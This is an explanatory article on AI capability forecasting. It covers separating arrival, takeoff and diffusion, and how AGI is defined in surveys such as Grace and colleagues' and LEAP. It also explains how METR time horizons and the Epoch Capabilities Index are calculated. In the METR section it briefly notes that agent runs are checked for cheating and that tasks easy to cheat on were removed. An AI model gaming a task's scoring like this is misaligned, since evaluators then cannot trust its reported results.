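# How to forecast whether, when and how fast AI capabilities will advance

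## Splitting one forecast into separate questions

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and how much will change as a result. Governments use these forecasts to plan regulation and defence, and companies use them to decide how many data centres to build. Forecasters work from expert surveys, prediction markets, trends in computing power and test results, and models of what happens once AI systems help develop their successors. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, though the exact threshold varies by source.

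Forecasts often reach the public as a single sentence with a date, such as "AI will transform the economy by 2035". This sentence combines four claims: (1) AI systems with the necessary capabilities will exist at some point; (2) the first of them will exist some time before 2035; (3) capabilities will then rise quickly to the level a transformed economy needs; and (4) people will use the systems widely enough for the change to show by 2035. Evidence for one claim can be nearly useless for another. For example, a rising test score helps predict when capable systems will arrive, but it hardly helps predict how long a hospital will take to change its procedures.

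A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability and cost, whether or not anyone uses it. It arrives when a system first has it. Takeoff is the period in which capabilities rise from one stated level to a much higher one. Spread, which economists call diffusion, is the growth in a capability's use after it arrives.

The question "how fast will AI advance?" can mean how quickly capabilities rise or how quickly use grows. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate disputes, because a forecaster can expect fast progress inside laboratories and slow change outside them without contradiction.

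### The chance of arrival and the date

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a capability will arrive. It divides the forecaster's confidence among the possible years, so it shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single date does not. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability will have arrived. The chance is 25% by the lower quartile and 75% by the upper quartile, so half of the probability lies between them.

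The median year in a forecast of when a capability will arrive is later than the most likely year. The capability cannot arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now, and this long tail of late dates pushes the median back. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, shows roughly the course of events that its authors thought most likely. Their medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so readers who took 2027 to be the median were one to eight years too early.

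A median also means little without a defined event. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Someone who expects that in 2028 may expect full AGI much later.

A distribution of dates still leaves open whether the capability will arrive at all. Two quantities are needed, and they multiply:

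P(arrival by year t) = p × F(t)

Here p is the chance that the capability ever arrives, and F(t) is the chance that it has arrived by the end of year t, given that it arrives at some point. The Forecasting Research Institute split its questions to a standing panel this way in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did. Most experts expected the event before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. Because the first question has an end date, its p is the chance of arrival before 2100 rather than ever, and F must also be conditional on arrival before 2100.

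Forecasters can disagree in ways that a single number doesn't show. For example, Ana might think a capability is almost sure to come but hard to build. Ben might doubt that the current approach can produce it at all, but think that if the approach works, it will work soon.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival at all (p) | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Lower quartile, median and upper quartile, if it arrives | 2032, 2038, 2048 | 2028, 2030, 2032 |
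| F(2035) | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Chance of arrival by 2035 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Chance of arrival by 2050 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Chance that it ever arrives, if it has not by the end of 2035 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

Ana and Ben give the same probability that the capability will arrive by 2035, but very different probabilities for 2050. The last row shows how likely each thinks it is to arrive eventually if it hasn't by 2035. This is the probability of arrival after 2035, p − p × F(2035), divided by the probability of no arrival by then, 1 − p × F(2035). Ana's estimate barely changes from her original p, while Ben now thinks arrival is very unlikely. Comparing their medians is also misleading. Ben's median of 2030 is earlier than Ana's 2038, but it applies only to the 40% of cases in which the capability arrives. Over all cases Ben has no median, because his total probability of arrival never reaches one half.

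F(t) is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated event happens. Forecasts of takeoff and spread are also conditional, because neither can begin before there is something to improve or adopt. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters state how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance alone whether a particular decision would raise or lower it.

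### From the laboratory to the economy

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from a working system to a changed society into three stages:

- Capability existence is the first time an AI system with the given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, before broad social effects appear.
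- Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will affect the economy. The RAND review gives the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, since purchasing, retraining and reorganisation could take fifteen years. To find out whether they disagree, one has to ask each of them to forecast the event the other has dated. If the researcher also expects no major effect on labour until 2045, they do not disagree. If the researcher expects that effect in 2032, they disagree about how long it will take to follow AGI, and arguing about when AGI will arrive cannot settle that.

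History gives some support for a long gap between technical advances and their economic effects. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that with computing and the internet, too, technical advances were necessary but not sufficient for an economic effect. The gap may be shorter for AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment, which electric motors could not do.

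Economists also have their own reason for forecasting late dates. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a chain of such tasks, the slowest link limits output, so growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19%. Jones accepts that capabilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to this idea of weak links. The camps therefore do disagree, but about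 what happens between the first stage and the third.

### Why "fast" does not mean "soon"

When takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate questions, but the usual terms make them easy to confuse. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, describes having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean a later one. The researcher Paul Christiano, who popularised the phrase, used it to mean that world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, while American income per person has grown by an average of 2% a year since 1870, a rate at which doubling takes 35 years.

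Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and a commenter suggested combining "rapid" or "gradual" with "soon" or "late". Even a smooth rise could be short, since capabilities could cover the whole distance in months without any jump. It is safest to name the starting and ending capability levels and give the time between them.

The date and the speed may also affect each other, though people disagree about the direction. Raemon weakly expected a smooth takeoff to come sooner, because useful early systems would help with the work on later ones. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a later arrival. The two views are compatible because they hold different things fixed. For a given difficulty of building AGI, early help from AI brings the date forward. When the difficulty is uncertain,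 though, someone who thinks every improvement is hard to make will expect gradual progress and a late arrival. A forecaster who answers the questions separately should still check that the answers make sense together.

### The combinations people hold

Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophic risk from AI expect AGI very early but real change in the world very late. She fixes the arrival date by supposing that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, then asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. On the fast view, AI far beyond human ability follows within months, and soon afterwards technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, machines must first take over the physical work of making chips and equipment, and the world becomes unrecognisable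 over some years. On a third view, research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down. Cotra also warns that people with the very earliest dates often have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put numbers on his answers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and later in the conversation 95% or more. He gave about an even chance that it would take only one to three years. A chance "within ten years" is already the product p × F(t), so Amodei's p must be at least 0.9. He expected a soft takeoff, smooth but steep, followed by a second exponential as the models spread through the economy. He expected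 trillions of dollars in revenue one or two years after the capability arrived, or five at most.

Anthropic would lose the most money by getting the last of these answers wrong. Amodei explained that a company that buys computing power expecting $1 trillion in yearly revenue goes bankrupt if it earns $800 billion. The company could be right about the technology and still fail because it misjudged by a year how fast it would spread.

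Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the opposite pattern, with a late start and then rapid progress. He thinks that today's language models will never become AGI and that a different kind of AI, which works more like the human brain, will arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years. He expects this approach to go from first seeming relevant to superintelligence within 0 to 2 years, before almost anyone has used it. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field. He measures from a lower level of capability than Cotra does, so their durations are not directly comparable.

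The economist Tyler Cowen is near the other extreme. In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus reports with disapproval that Cowen declared OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, to be AGI. Yet in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and says this guess does not depend on pessimism about the models. If an economy grew by 2.5% a year instead of 2%, it would be about 16% larger after thirty years.

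Patel himself, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects a later arrival than Amodei and almost no delay afterwards.

| | Arrival | Rise in capabilities | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, interviewed by Patel | Even odds within one to three years of February 2026 | Smooth but steep | Trillions in revenue one to five years later |
| Byrnes | 5 to 25 years | From seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in 0 to 2 years | Little or none before superintelligence |
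| Cowen | 2025, according to Marcus | No pessimism about the models | Half a point of extra growth a year |
| Patel | One to two decades | Gradual, with no runaway leader | Very quick once AI matches human workers |

Patel's position implies an objection to separating capability from spread. He calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for things the models cannot yet do. Firms hire people all the time, he argues, although hiring is costly and risky. An AI system with a human worker's abilities would be far easier to take on, and could read a company's entire files in minutes. On his view, if firms are not buying such labour, it is probably because it does not exist yet, and a forecaster who blames slow adoption has put the arrival date too early.

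Amodei agreed that AGI had not arrived, but insisted that delays in adoption are real. Large companies start using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, many months later than start-ups do, even though the tool is the same, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to plan its introduction. Forecasters can use this comparison to distinguish slow adoption from missing capability. If some users already get a job done with a system and others have not begun, the delay is in adoption. If nobody can get the system to do the job at an acceptable cost and reliability, the capability has not arrived, however well the system scores on tests.

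## Defining the event so that the forecast can be judged

A forecast that a capability will arrive can be right or wrong only if people can tell afterwards whether it arrived. "AGI by 2030" fails this test because two people could look at the same AI system in 2030 and disagree about whether it is AGI. Whoever writes the forecast question has to decide how good the system must be, at how much of the work and at what cost, and who will judge the result. Each of these choices can move the forecast by years.

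### Five definitions compared

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues; survey run in 2023, journal publication in 2025) defines two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

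The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI progress could accelerate as AI takes over AI research, defines two more milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete. A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

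The fifth definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

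| | HLMI | FAOL | SAR | TED-AI | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it must match or beat | Human workers, no percentile given | Human workers, no percentile given | The top human AI researchers | Top human experts | 90th-percentile professionals, as they performed in 2025 |
| Share of the work | Every task | Every occupation | All AI research and development | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least 90% of tasks in each occupation |
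| Physical work | Included | Included | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Cost limit | Cheaper than people | Cheaper than people | None stated | None stated | Five times the cost of people |
| Existence or use | Feasible, even if nobody uses it | Feasible, even if nobody uses it | Exists | Exists | Exists and is on sale |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | More than half of the panel |

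The level of human performance is easy to misreport. LEAP's question sets it at the 90th percentile, but a footnote to the results describes the event as AI outperforming "the top human performance", a much higher standard. The base year also matters because human performance can change. If accountants use AI to become better at their jobs, the standard rises for a system that has to beat the accountants of its own day. LEAP avoids this by fixing the standard at its 2025 level.

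The larger the share of tasks a definition requires machines to do, the more the forecast depends on the hardest tasks. HLMI cannot arrive while there is even one task that machines cannot do, so a forecast of HLMI is largely about the last few tasks. Under LEAP's definition, a system can fail at a tenth of the tasks in every occupation and still be AGI. If employers need people for that tenth, LEAP's AGI could exist before machines can fully take over any job.

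Two surveys can use the same name for an event but differ on whether it includes physical work, and leaving that out removes the need for capable robots. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast for it was 2030. The difference between that date and Grace and colleagues' date for HLMI doesn't show that experts have changed their minds, because the 2030 forecast is for an easier event and came from volunteers in a forecasting exercise rather than a broad sample of AI researchers.

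Cost and availability matter most for the first systems of a new kind. A system that does an accountant's work at three times an accountant's cost could count towards LEAP's AGI but not towards HLMI. A system that an AI company keeps for its own researchers could be an SAR, but LEAP would not count it until the company sold it. Grace and colleagues used a looser criterion for individual tasks, calling a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before any system performs it, and so before it arrives in the sense defined in the previous section.

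A question also needs a way to decide its outcome, and the simplest is a published test result. In the same round of questions, LEAP's panellists forecast when AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks on a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's figures will settle that question, but they cover only software. A panel of judges can decide a question about something as broad as AGI, but its members may disagree or be wrong.

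### What AI researchers answered in 2023

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 to take a survey. They offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views. They received 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses. The share of respondents who worked in industry was only 61% of the share among non-respondents, but the researchers found no sign of strong bias overall. 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive.

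Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The median is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. Some people answered "never". The researchers entered these answers as 100 million years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), so the average curve combines doubts about whether HLMI will arrive with beliefs about when.

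| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 | 2116 |

In just over a year, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. These figures show only what researchers thought in late 2023. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still to come as of October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

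The form of the question had a large effect on the forecasts. A randomly chosen half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues found that people who named years put the 50% chance at 17 years, in about 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it at 34 years, in about 2057. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the published median gives them equal weight.

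This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between the two surveys. The change still appears to be real, because both surveys used the same two forms. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined answer of 37 years for both forms.

Wording can matter far more when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events and their odds.

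### The 69-year gap

The median date for FAOL is 69 years later than the median for HLMI, although the two ought to be similar. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. If anything, FAOL should come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain it.

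Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem harder than reading the word "task" does. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, and that they may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines.

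Even specialists can make the last mistake. The survey's instructions to respondents included "Think feasibility, not adoption," but Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

Other answers in the survey are just as hard to reconcile. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. They gave HLMI the same chance within 24 years, although HLMI includes the ability to solve such problems. Different people answered different questions, so individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves, but the averages are inconsistent with each other.

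The gap is much smaller for the 10% dates, which are only ten years apart. When an averaged curve rises slowly, a modest difference in probability can shift the year it reaches 50% by decades. A forecaster comparing two surveys should therefore also compare their probabilities for the same year.

A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research areas had covered during their careers, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This weakly supports the earlier HLMI date, because it concerns separate research areas and assumes a steady pace.

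"AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" is therefore a poor summary of the survey, as is the same sentence with 2116. The survey is better evidence that researchers' expected dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, because the questions' wording stayed the same. Better definitions would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions.

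### When 23% was not a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP, in which the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In this scenario AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

Critics pointed out that the 23% was a forecast of a share of votes, not the probability of a scenario. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. A vote share and a probability can be very different. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate almost certain to win.

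Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, a share b will choose it anyway. Then:

Expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Three forecasters with very different beliefs can all arrive at 23%:

| | Carla | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress (p) | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | 95% | 100% | 50% |
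| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% | 23% |

Only Dev, who trusts the panel completely, has a probability equal to the expected share. Nobody asked the panellists for a and b, so p can't be calculated from their answers. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, which rewards giving the expected share, so Carla should answer 23%. Under absolute error, Carla should answer 15%, the share Carla considers 90% likely. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The 23% probably mixes vote shares with ordinary probabilities.

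The critics had two other complaints. Choosing the best match among three scenarios shows only that the other two fit less well, not that the events in it will happen. And the slow scenario involved a good deal of progress, including AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so anyone who expected less had no option to choose. A member of the institute's team replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true, which suggests that readers disagreed about the present as well as the future.

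The institute corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. Its researchers defended using a panel, saying that a vote in 2030 gives them a result to score forecasts against. One of them added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

The institute needed an outcome it could score, which justifies using a vote, but it didn't have to ask for a vote share. It could have asked for the probability that "rapid" would get the most votes, which it could also score in 2030. Its 2026 question about whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists takes roughly this form. The answer is a true probability, but it is the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not that AGI will exist.

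### Checking the wording of a question

Take the claim that "AI will soon replace accountants". A forecaster can turn it into something that people can judge in five steps:

1. Separate capability from use. "Replace" could mean that AI can do the work or that firms employ fewer accountants. These need separate questions, and the steps below deal with the first.
2. Put numbers on the standard. Here the system must do at least 90% of a fixed set of 200 accounting tasks, none of them physical, as well as the median qualified accountant did in 2025, at no greater cost.
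3. Name the judge and the deadline. Five examiners, chosen now, will grade the work by the end of 2030 without knowing whether a person or a machine did it.
4. Decide whether the answer should be a probability, a year or a share, and report it as the same thing. If there are enough forecasters, ask half for a year and half for a probability, and publish both results if they differ widely.
5. Invent some awkward outcomes and see whether two people reach the same verdict. If a company has a system that passes but won't sell it, for example, the wording so far doesn't settle the matter. Adding "commercially available" does.

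The question then reads: "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2030, at least three of the five examiners will find that a commercially available AI system has completed at least 90% of the 200 tasks as well as the median qualified accountant did in 2025, at no greater cost?" A companion question could be "How many accountants will firms employ in 2035?"

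## Measuring how fast capabilities are advancing now

Knowing how fast AI is improving today helps forecast when a capability will arrive. A single benchmark, or test of AI, is a poor guide to that speed, because models that all score near 0%, or all near 100%, can differ greatly in ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that models move between these extremes too quickly for any single benchmark to show a long trend.

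Two measures are meant to solve this problem. METR's time horizon rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and there is no limit to how long a task can be. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. "Length" means the time a human expert needs. Agents typically finish several times faster when they succeed, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it publishes its scores. METR works in four steps:

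1. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task, then checks the runs for cheating and corrects the scores.
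4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task, in minutes in the examples below. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls more steeply each time the length doubles. Rearranging the formula gives the two horizons:

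50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.386)/β)

The number 1.386 is ln(0.8/0.2). Suppose an agent makes 60 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 60 | 54 | 42 | 18 | 6 |
| Success rate | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Success rate on the fitted curve | 91% | 68% | 32% | 9% |

The best-fitting curve for these results has α = 5.23 and β = 0.757. It crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at 34 minutes. The agent never attempted a task of either length, so both horizons depend on the curve having the right shape.

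A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56. If the curve held at the extremes, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

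An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its agents to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who has to learn about a project before starting, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. METR also excludes jobs that people could easily split up, so a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

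### Turning a doubling time into yearly growth

Forecasters usually describe growth in time horizons by its doubling time. If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |

Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the projected horizon over a year or two. A one-hour horizon grows to 64 hours in two years if it doubles every four months, and to about 100 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

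### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the method in March 2025 and found that the longest horizon among available models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published revised scores, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It had expanded the task set from 170 to 228, removed some tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

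| Model | Original 50% horizon | Revised 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval for the revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
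| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by about a third mainly because METR had changed the tasks. Since older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the trend between them became steeper:

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
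|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not re-test any models from before 2023, so the revised trend since 2019 uses the original scores for those models. METR also rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

The choice of starting year matters more than the change of tasks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 from there gives a horizon of about 22 hours at the end of 2026, compared with 45 hours for the trend since 2023 and 124 hours for the trend since 2024. A doubling time therefore needs to be quoted with its starting year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the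 doubling time on METR's original chart at four months. That matches the revised trend since 2023, but METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months.

The newest models soon reached the limits of the revised tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. On 8 May METR added the last result to its original chart, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The Mythos Preview result is therefore best read as "16 hours or more".

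On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

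These figures fit the earlier ones fairly well. Three doublings would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to about 43 hours, slightly more than a 40-hour week. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take just under 11 months, from late November 2025 to mid-October 2026. This is only a rough check, because METR used different tasks for the new scores, and the January revision showed that changing the tasks can move a score by half.

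### Tasks that need judgement

Time horizons might be growing fastest on the kind of work that is easiest to train for and to test. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This kind of training is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. For example, a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

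METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise, and welcomed the new tests.

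These results show that success on long software tasks does not guarantee good judgement, even about AI research, but they don't show how fast judgement is improving. If no model produces a useful design, they all score zero, so the test can't distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that is far off. Scoring arguments may become the more useful test for forecasters, because it can show models getting closer to human performance before they reach it. Until there are several rounds of results, a doubling time of 3.6 months applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a similar warning about the faster growth it found on other measures.

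### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The ECI gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks, even if the models weren't all tested on the same ones. For example, if an old model and an intermediate one were tested on one benchmark, and the intermediate model and a new one were tested on a harder benchmark, the old and new models can be compared through the intermediate one.

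Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI estimates C for every model and D and a for every benchmark together, choosing the values that best match all the scores.

On a benchmark with a = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models one, two and three units more capable score 73%, 88% and 95%. An improvement from 88% to 95% therefore counts as much as one from 50% to 73%. This follows from the shape of the curve Epoch AI chose. It seems reasonable, since the last questions on a test are often the hardest, but a different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

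Epoch AI then converts the units to a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has exactly 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has exactly 150. That is a rise of 20 points in less than 14 months, or about 18 points a year.

A score of zero does not mean "no capability", so differences in points can't be converted to percentages. GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C. The points also don't correspond to any particular job. Nguyen and Fithian say that combining so many benchmarks makes the scores much harder to interpret than METR's minutes and hours.

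The scores also have margins of error. In Epoch AI's figures for models released up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. GPT-5.2 had 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. The intervals overlap too much to tell from the ECI which model was better.

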